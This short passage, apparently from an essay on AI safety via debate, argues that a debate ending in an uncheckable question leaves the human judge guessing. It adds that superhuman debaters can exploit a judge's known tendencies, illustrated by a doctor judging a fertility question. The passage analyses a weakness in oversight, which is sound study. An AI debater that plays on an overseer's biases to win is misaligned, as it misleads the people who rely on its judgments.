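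When a dispute ends in a step that nobody can check, the judge has to go by which oracle sounds more convincing. In the mathematics of debate, the human's answer to the final question is correct by definition. But a doctor asked whether two years of slight changes to a receptor will make a patient infertile can only guess, and two superhuman debaters will both know which way the doctor tends to guess.
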